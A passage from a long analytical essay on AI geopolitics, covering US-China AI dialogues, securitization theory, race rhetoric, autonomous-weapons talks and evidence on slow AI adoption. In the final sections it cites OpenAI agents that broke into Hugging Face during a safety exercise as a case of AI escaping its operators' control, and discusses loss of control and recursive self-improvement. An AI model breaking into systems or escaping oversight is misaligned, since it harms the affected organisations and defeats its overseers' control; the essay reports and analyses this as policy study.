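Governments may also stop answering a hotline just when it is most useful. Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. Their armed forces held new talks on crisis communication in November 2026. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because officials in Washington disagreed. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information sent through it.

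### A patchwork of overlapping bodies

Some governments are making AI agreements with willing partners instead of waiting for a single world agency. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, promised to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI, the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reported in *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Australia joined the American-led group and in the same month agreed to a separate AI dialogue with China, the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Its foreign ministry spokesman describes talks with Washington as one pathway among others in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

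A patchwork of separate bodies is quick to start, and the failure of one doesn't bring down the rest. Countries such as Australia can also carry information between the camps. But a club usually leaves out the rival whose restraint matters most. Close allies can agree on strict rules for chips without reassuring China, which may see those rules as part of the race. Hatz also reports a worry that a club of advanced states will deepen the division between states that have the technology and those that don't, a complaint many states also make about the nuclear regime.

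### What governments have agreed so far

Since 2023, governments have mostly held talks and produced shared assessments. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The signatories accepted no verifiable limits, and in Paris the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the joint statement. The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio assess the evidence on risks without recommending policies. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue, both limited to non-military AI. These bodies may help governments reach the shared view of stability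 that Boudreaux and colleagues find missing, but they can't order anyone to stop.

The United States and China had one official round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, as the headline of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) indicates. Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Its announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. The two governments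 also used different terms in public. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of artificial intelligence.

The US and China confirmed a session of their officials' AI dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there is no public confirmation that it took place. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI at a separate leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on it, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

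The Shenzhen meeting did produce something closer to a promise. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his spoken account but no agreed text, and his wording shifts from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The difference is large, since an automatic defence against incoming missiles might break the first rule but satisfy the second. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* cites the Chinese summary, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Neither account includes a way to check compliance. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same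 week the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Liberal institutionalists can fairly say that fierce competition didn't prevent an agreement, though realists can answer that neither side gave up anything it could measure.

Companies have made more specific promises than these. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 of them promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside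 auditors would be better than a company's own word, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore an auditor's criticism or leave. Rival governments also have no part in the checking.

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding commitment with a body responsible for checking compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. European regulators therefore already use computing power as a warning sign,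 much as the inspection proposals would.

The Act applies to what companies offer in Europe and exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can therefore fine an American laboratory over a commercial model, but it can't inspect a secret project in Nevada or Xinjiang. The United States and China, whose rivalry realists fear most, still have no agreement that would let either catch the other cheating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought, though, that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in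 the other.

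## The constructivist case: talk and policy help to make the threat

Realists and liberal institutionalists both start with rivals who already fear each other, while constructivists ask how the fear arose. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons were less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. Britain could do far more damage, so the difference lies in what Americans believe about the two governments rather than in the weapons. Those beliefs grew out of decades of dealings with each.

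Constructivists say much the same about AI. Whether a program can find security holes is a technical fact, but officials decide whether to treat the program as a product, a hazard or a weapon in a rival's hands. Speeches, reports and laws influence that decision, so they may also influence how dangerous AI becomes.

### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known account of this process, securitization theory, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, claims that the survival of something people value, such as a state, a culture or humanity, is under threat and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that would otherwise meet resistance, such as secrecy or emergency powers.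 If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".

The theory explains why a claim persuades people, not whether it is true. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that an issue can become a security matter without endangering a state's survival. A real danger can also fail to become a security matter because nobody with authority speaks up.

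The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement shows how the steps apply to AI. The speakers were prominent researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, so they wanted to protect humanity. Their audience was the public and, above all, governments. But the statement didn't ask for any particular measure, exceptional or otherwise.

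Five months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say such requirements fit within normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face similar ones. The order relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which makes it look slightly less normal. Nobody can say how much the statement contributed to the order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The signatories made a securitizing move, but the American government never fully accepted it.

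### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Officials who speak of a threat name an enemy and demand urgent, exceptional action, while those who speak of a risk describe conditions that might lead to harm and ask for precautions, such as safety margins and monitoring. Both approaches differ from ordinary politics, in which governments weigh safety against other goals and compromise.

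They coded passages in each text by subject. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67 percent of the codings concerned militarisation and 3.34 percent regulation. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. The institution that writes a text therefore seems to matter a good deal. The president may matter too, because most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. The sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

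Many scientists and technical organisations describe AI as a danger to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization and think it could help great powers cooperate, whereas national security talk tends to set them against each other. In 2024, for example, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. But national measures can protect people in other countries too. If the US government makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

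Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management to threat talk, and would eventually like governments to handle AI through ordinary politics. They expect risk management to make cooperation easier because a government can manage a risk without naming an enemy. They admit that constant talk of risk can also make people feel permanently insecure and accept more surveillance. Their preference is reasonable, but it rests mainly on theory and comparisons with other fields. An analysis of American documents can't show that risk-based policies prevent more harm, or that Beijing would trust them more.

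### What three governments mean by "safety"

Governments may also use the same word for different problems. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) asked why governments that all promise safe AI regulate it so differently. They compared official EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and the Global AI Governance Initiative.

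They used software to build a network of words for each of the three. The software moved a frame of 15 words along the texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. For two words *x* and *y*, the strength of the association is

log₂[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*,*y*),

where P is the share of frames that contain the word or the pair. The score is zero if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10 percent of frames, "testing" in 1 percent and both in 0.5 percent. Chance would put both in only 0.1 percent, so they meet five times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.30.

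Guo and Zhang also measured how many other words each word was linked to, and which words had the best-connected neighbours. They took the second measure as a sign of how a government puts its policy into practice.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | high risk | risk | safety/security (*anquan*) |
| Best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |
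| Closest to "safety" | health, security | robustness, reliability | stability, testing |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system whose performance it can improve, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to combine the two aims. In their view, the three governments regulate different things under one name, and technical adjustments alone can't align their rules. They add that this undermines the realist view that states are competing over a single asset.

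The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. In the European texts, "health" appears in 975 frames, and "safety" appears in 715 of those. In the American texts, "machine learning" appears eight times and falls into 120 frames, or 15 per appearance. "Robustness" falls into only 15 frames, so its link with safety apparently rests on a single appearance of the word, as does that of "reliability". "Finance" appears six times and may score highly simply because American officials often list finance, education and employment together.

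Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts don't show how officials enforce the rules, that they left out the rest of the world, and that the wording may change. Their conclusion about realism also goes too far, because two governments can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still compete for the same chips. But the study gives negotiators a reason to define their terms. If Washington proposes joint safety tests, meaning tests of reliability, Beijing may agree but expect tests of what a chatbot tells people about politics.

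### How talk of a race can help to start one

The word "race" has caused more concern than "safety". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to neglect safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the language, which exist even if nobody is racing yet. Talk of a race makes cooperation look naive because it implies that one side must lose, and it may lead governments to start racing. They suggested that researchers present AI as a shared project instead. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

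In the realists' game, this argument works when a state gains less from racing alone than from mutual restraint. Its choice then depends on how far it trusts its rival, so speeches that lower its trust can make it race even if nobody's technology has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state races whatever anyone says. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore matters most if the benefit of coming first is modest, or if racing is dangerous for the winner too.

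In the late 1950s many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had at most a few dozen, fewer than the United States. The American government still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. This looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the air force and its suppliers wanted new missiles anyway, so the United States might have built many of them without the false alarm.

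A commentary from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that a country has less to fear from falling behind than from a perceived race that makes everyone deploy unsafe AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the psychology behind this. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a competitive game, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. People also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The results suggest that a false report of being behind could make a laboratory or government take more risks. However, the experiment didn't test whether political speeches have the same effect as players' positions in a game.

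Governments already use the language of a race to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it among officials and AI companies in both the United States and China. This is an unusual kind of securitization because the exceptional measure is to leave companies alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which officials accept at least a 10 percent risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

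Militaries may lower their standards for the same reason. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. No society has agreed on a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to set looser standards of their own. An army that adopts unreliable AI to stay ahead may give its enemies new weaknesses to exploit.

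Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about military software, which should have to meet the same standards as other equipment that can kill people by mistake. But they treat talk of an arms race and talk of extinction as parts of one argument for faster adoption, even though many people who fear extinction want AI companies to slow down.

### Algorithms as security tools

Joe Burton is concerned about the harm that security policy has already done. In *Algorithmic extremism?* (2023), he notes that people often present AI as a tool for countering violent extremism, and argues that algorithms also radicalise people, polarise societies and spread racism. He partly blames securitization. According to Lancaster University's *AI should be better understood and managed*, he thinks that presenting technology as an existential threat has influenced how people design and use AI and contributed to the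 harm it does.

This is plausible for systems that security agencies buy. An agency that fears an attack will tend to accept more false alarms, and the people it wrongly flags may lose trust in the state. The argument is weaker for social media, where companies built recommendation systems mainly to hold users' attention and sell advertising. The effect of those systems on polarisation is also uncertain. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of some American users with chronological ones, and found no significant change in polarisation after three months. That doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects on the small number of people already drawn to violence.

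### Norms that restrain

If talk and habit can worsen a threat, they can also reduce it. Nina Tannenwald has argued that a "nuclear taboo" helps explain why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind. The bombs remained just as destructive, but leaders came to see using them as unacceptable. Constructivists who study AI weapons hope for a similar taboo.

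In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter explained why campaigns for such norms begin when they do. She argued that a few well-connected organisations greatly influence which causes others consider worthwhile, and that the seriousness of a problem doesn't decide whether activists take it up. Autonomous weapons were one of her cases. A small group of academics had warned about them for years, but the issue spread quickly once Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the next year.

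In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that armies also create norms without a campaign, through the way they develop and use weapons. In air defence, for example, an operator may have only seconds to decide whether to trust a computer that has identified an incoming missile. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. If armies get used to this kind of supervision, they may come to regard a person pressing a button as sufficient human control, and a later treaty may accept that standard.

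Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so advocates have some reason to think that a ban can come early. In 2019 the members adopted principles under which people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that they reaffirmed these principles at a review conference in 2021 but made little other progress.

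The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise under which government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

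The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". InfoCom reported that some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s. Their treaty has made landmines less acceptable even in some countries that never signed, though several European members have recently left it because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might also set a standard, but it wouldn't stop those powers from building the weapons.

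Activists say that drones have already chosen and attacked targets on their own in a few conflicts, but armies haven't yet introduced such weapons widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. If Bode is right, what armies do over the next two years may affect the norm as much as what the experts write.

### Attacks are real whatever people call them

Critics of constructivism can point out that an attack does damage whatever anyone calls it. For example, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so whether or not a government had declared them a threat. Realists can add that a government is still vulnerable to a rival's cyberweapons even if it speaks about them more calmly.

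Most constructivists would agree that material facts matter. Buzan and his colleagues wrote that a speaker can more easily persuade an audience by pointing to something people already consider dangerous, such as tanks or polluted water. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, similarly says that the ways politicians frame AI "do not float free from material conditions". But constructivists claim that the facts leave several responses open. Beijing could treat a break-in by an American AI agent as an accident, a crime or an act of war, and only the last could lead to a war.

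This reply defends constructivism as an account of how governments respond to danger, but constructivists still need engineers and intelligence analysts to measure it. Without those measurements, critics of alarm may talk a government out of precautions it needs. Nathan Sears, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, studied cases in which states failed to treat dangers to all humanity as security issues. He mainly blamed rivalry between great powers.

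## The case that AI changes power and economies slowly

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the winners of past industrial revolutions were the countries that put a new general-purpose technology to work across their economies, whether or not they had invented it. He thinks that how a country uses AI matters more than whether it builds the best systems first, which is what politicians usually mean by an AI race. The spread of such technologies into ordinary use, which economists call diffusion, has usually taken decades. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a rival's breakthrough is less alarming than adherents of the dominance doctrine believe.

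### Why inventors don't always win

Ding argues against the view that great powers rise by dominating a few "leading sectors", such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. On that view, the first country to dominate such a sector earns monopoly profits and converts them into power.

Ding's first case is Britain, where ironmakers began using Cort's puddling process in the late 1700s. The process made wrought iron cheap, but iron goods were never a large share of British exports and didn't earn large monopoly profits, as he explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI Leadership* (2022). The main economic benefit came only after about 1815, once cheap iron had encouraged precision machining and many industries were using iron machinery.

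The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 without leading in science. Britain, France and Germany all made sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, but American manufacturers used such tools in more industries and made standard parts that fitted any copy of a product. Ding puts this down largely to training, because having many competent engineers mattered more than having a few brilliant ones. Britain educated too few mechanical engineers, while Germany educated plenty but taught them mostly theory and gave them weak links to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act set up universities that taught the "mechanical arts", and the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades.

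Japan is the case closest to present fears. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) describes how American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese firms led in important parts of those industries, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy, and the United States stayed ahead.

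Other scholars question whether diffusion explains these outcomes. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang objects that Japan was unlikely ever to catch up, because it had far fewer people than the United States and its governments avoided economic reform. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output reached 71 percent of America's, and its output per person about 85 percent. These figures make the American fear look reasonable for its time, but Kang may still be right about why it didn't come true.

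Daniel Drezner complains that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has spread. Ding answers that researchers have made some progress, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. A bigger difficulty is that scholars have only three industrial revolutions to study, and a scholar who knows who won can usually find an institution that seems to explain the outcome. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask Ding to specify in advance what effective training looks like. They also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread.

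### What a head start is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why slow diffusion makes a sudden lead less valuable. Suppose country A gets a new AI technology two years before country B, and each then spreads it through its economy at a steady pace. If full adoption takes 40 years in both, A has reached only 5 percent of its economy when B starts, and its lead never exceeds 5 percentage points. If B needs only 25 years, it overtakes A a little more than five years after A started. By year 27, B uses the technology everywhere and A uses it in about two-thirds of its economy.

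A head start gives a larger lead when adoption is fast. If country A starts adopting AI two years before country B, and full adoption takes ten years in both, A leads by 20 percent of the economy. If full adoption takes two years, A finishes just as B begins. A sudden economic lead therefore requires AI to spread much faster than electricity or computers did. Ding said in 2022 that AI's effect on national productivity might not appear for four decades if it follows the earlier pattern. That would be the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the 2010s.

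The calculation also assumes that B can get the technology, as countries usually have been able to. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in the rich OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He advised the senators to stay calm about China, which ranked much higher on measures of invention than of diffusion. He also advised them to fund AI training at community colleges and services that help small businesses adopt AI.

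Ding told the senators that his argument applies less to military power, where being first may matter more. But he added that armed forces, too, may field an advanced weapon long before most of their units can use it. In April 2025 he told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that both armies and businesses were still in the very early days of using AI effectively on a wide scale. Slow adoption is some comfort to a government worried about a rival's army as a whole, but less to one worried about a weapon that a single small unit can operate, such as a program for breaking into networks.

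### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI's effect on society in general. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, opposes treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. They expect AI to transform most fields over decades.

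They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A model that can summarise court judgments, for instance, isn't yet a dependable tool for legal research. Once a company has built that tool, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that bills by the hour may have to change how it charges before its clients save any money.

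Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as a historical example. Owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around electric power and reorganised the work, which took nearly 40 years. Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

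They conclude that society has time to respond, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Employers, courts and regulators have many chances to intervene between a breakthrough and its effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, recommends resilience, the ability of institutions to adapt quickly to harms nobody foresaw. The guide also separates an economic argument from a safety argument, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

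*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The objection has some force. Electricity could not do the work of electrical engineers, but if AI becomes good enough to build products, train users and reorganise offices, it could remove some of the barriers on which the forecast of slow change depends.

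Narayanan has since become more cautious on this point. The 2025 guide says that the thesis holds even if AI starts to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the systems. It concedes only in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote given in July 2026, includes the exception in its first argument, which is that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The revised thesis is easier to defend, but it no longer does much to reassure people who fear such a discontinuity.

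Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, and the second looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded, but few people would have expected such a gap from a technology close to the human limit.

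### Slow adoption in the figures

American businesses are adopting AI gradually. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so the real date could be much earlier or later. The figures also don't distinguish firms that have rebuilt their business around AI from those that use a chatbot to draft letters.

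Large companies are adopting AI faster, but it has hardly affected their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Ding and Narayanan would both expect this delay, but it could equally mean that some firms are buying tools they don't need.

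Demirer, Musolff and Yang provide better evidence of where the gains shrink. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 on design, testing and approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 30 percent more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 percent more unless AI also sped up the other 64 hours. This calculation is generous because it treats more code as more useful work, and it doesn't explain why downloads did not rise.

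### Fast progress in the figures

AI's measured abilities are growing much faster than its use in business. METR estimates each AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently estimated that the horizon is doubling about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase each year.

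Since METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, nobody can tell from them whether the trend has continued. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear way to score the answer, and few jobs consist of such problems. A system that fails half the time also needs someone to catch the failures. But these limits delay businesses, which need AI they can rely on, more than they delay criminals, who can try a hundred times and need to succeed only once.

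ChatGPT's growth is often cited as evidence that AI is spreading fast. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart shows it far ahead of Instagram, Netflix and others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises the chart because the other services started under different conditions, and because the first two months mainly reflect curious people trying something new. According to the guide, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. However, Sam Altman reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population, so use evidently spread beyond the early enthusiasts.

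Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can give millions of people a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. This is good evidence that access alone doesn't change habits. But the guide also says that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically, so a change to the product removed a barrier that had looked like slow human learning. Changing a hospital or a tax office is harder than changing a product. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) thinks people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

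AI companies' use of AI in their own research is a more serious challenge to the slow view. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Both companies were measuring their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and Help Net Security reported that over half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

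Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases can't establish a general limit, and any limit may not last, because the systems are improving quickly.

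An AI company can also adopt AI faster than almost anyone else. Its staff understand the technology and already work on computers, and the company doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a regulator before using a new model in its own research. If recursive self-improvement happens, it could therefore begin while most American businesses still use no AI. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold it back, though limited computing power and slow experiments might.

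### Dangers that need few users

Slow diffusion is a good reason not to fear that a rival will suddenly dominate the world economy. To dominate it, a country has to change how millions of people work, and its rivals can see this happening and copy it. Sudden mass unemployment would also require wide adoption, although particular groups of workers may suffer much earlier.

A cyberattack doesn't need wide adoption, since one skilled group with one capable system can break into many networks. Slow diffusion can make the danger worse. Suppose criminals start using a new tool for finding security holes a month after its release, while hospitals take two years to update their software. The hospitals are exposed for 23 months. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the holes first, and that resilient institutions recover from attacks. Those are sensible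 aims, but they depend on defenders adopting AI quickly, and the rest of the theory gives little reason to expect that of a hospital. In the 2025 guide, they themselves use American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how badly institutions can lag.

An AI system doesn't need customers to escape its operators' control. It could do so inside the company that built it, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did during a safety exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm comes from deployment covers such a case only if "deployment" includes a company's own tests and research, and then harm may follow development very quickly.

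Their answer to this fear therefore has to rest on their separate argument about safety. The 2025 guide says that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", a claim about security engineering that figures on business adoption can't support. In Yascha Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them. He also said many bottlenecks lie between better AI and such an outcome. Most of the bottlenecks he and Kapoor have documented, such as retraining staff and reorganising firms, slow people who are trying to use AI productively.

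## The sociological case that alarm serves interests

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the larger fears with evidence about what happens when people use AI. Other critics ask who gains when the public is afraid. Companies, researchers, charities and politicians can use a forecast of catastrophe to get money or attention, years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

### How a forecast pays before anyone can check it

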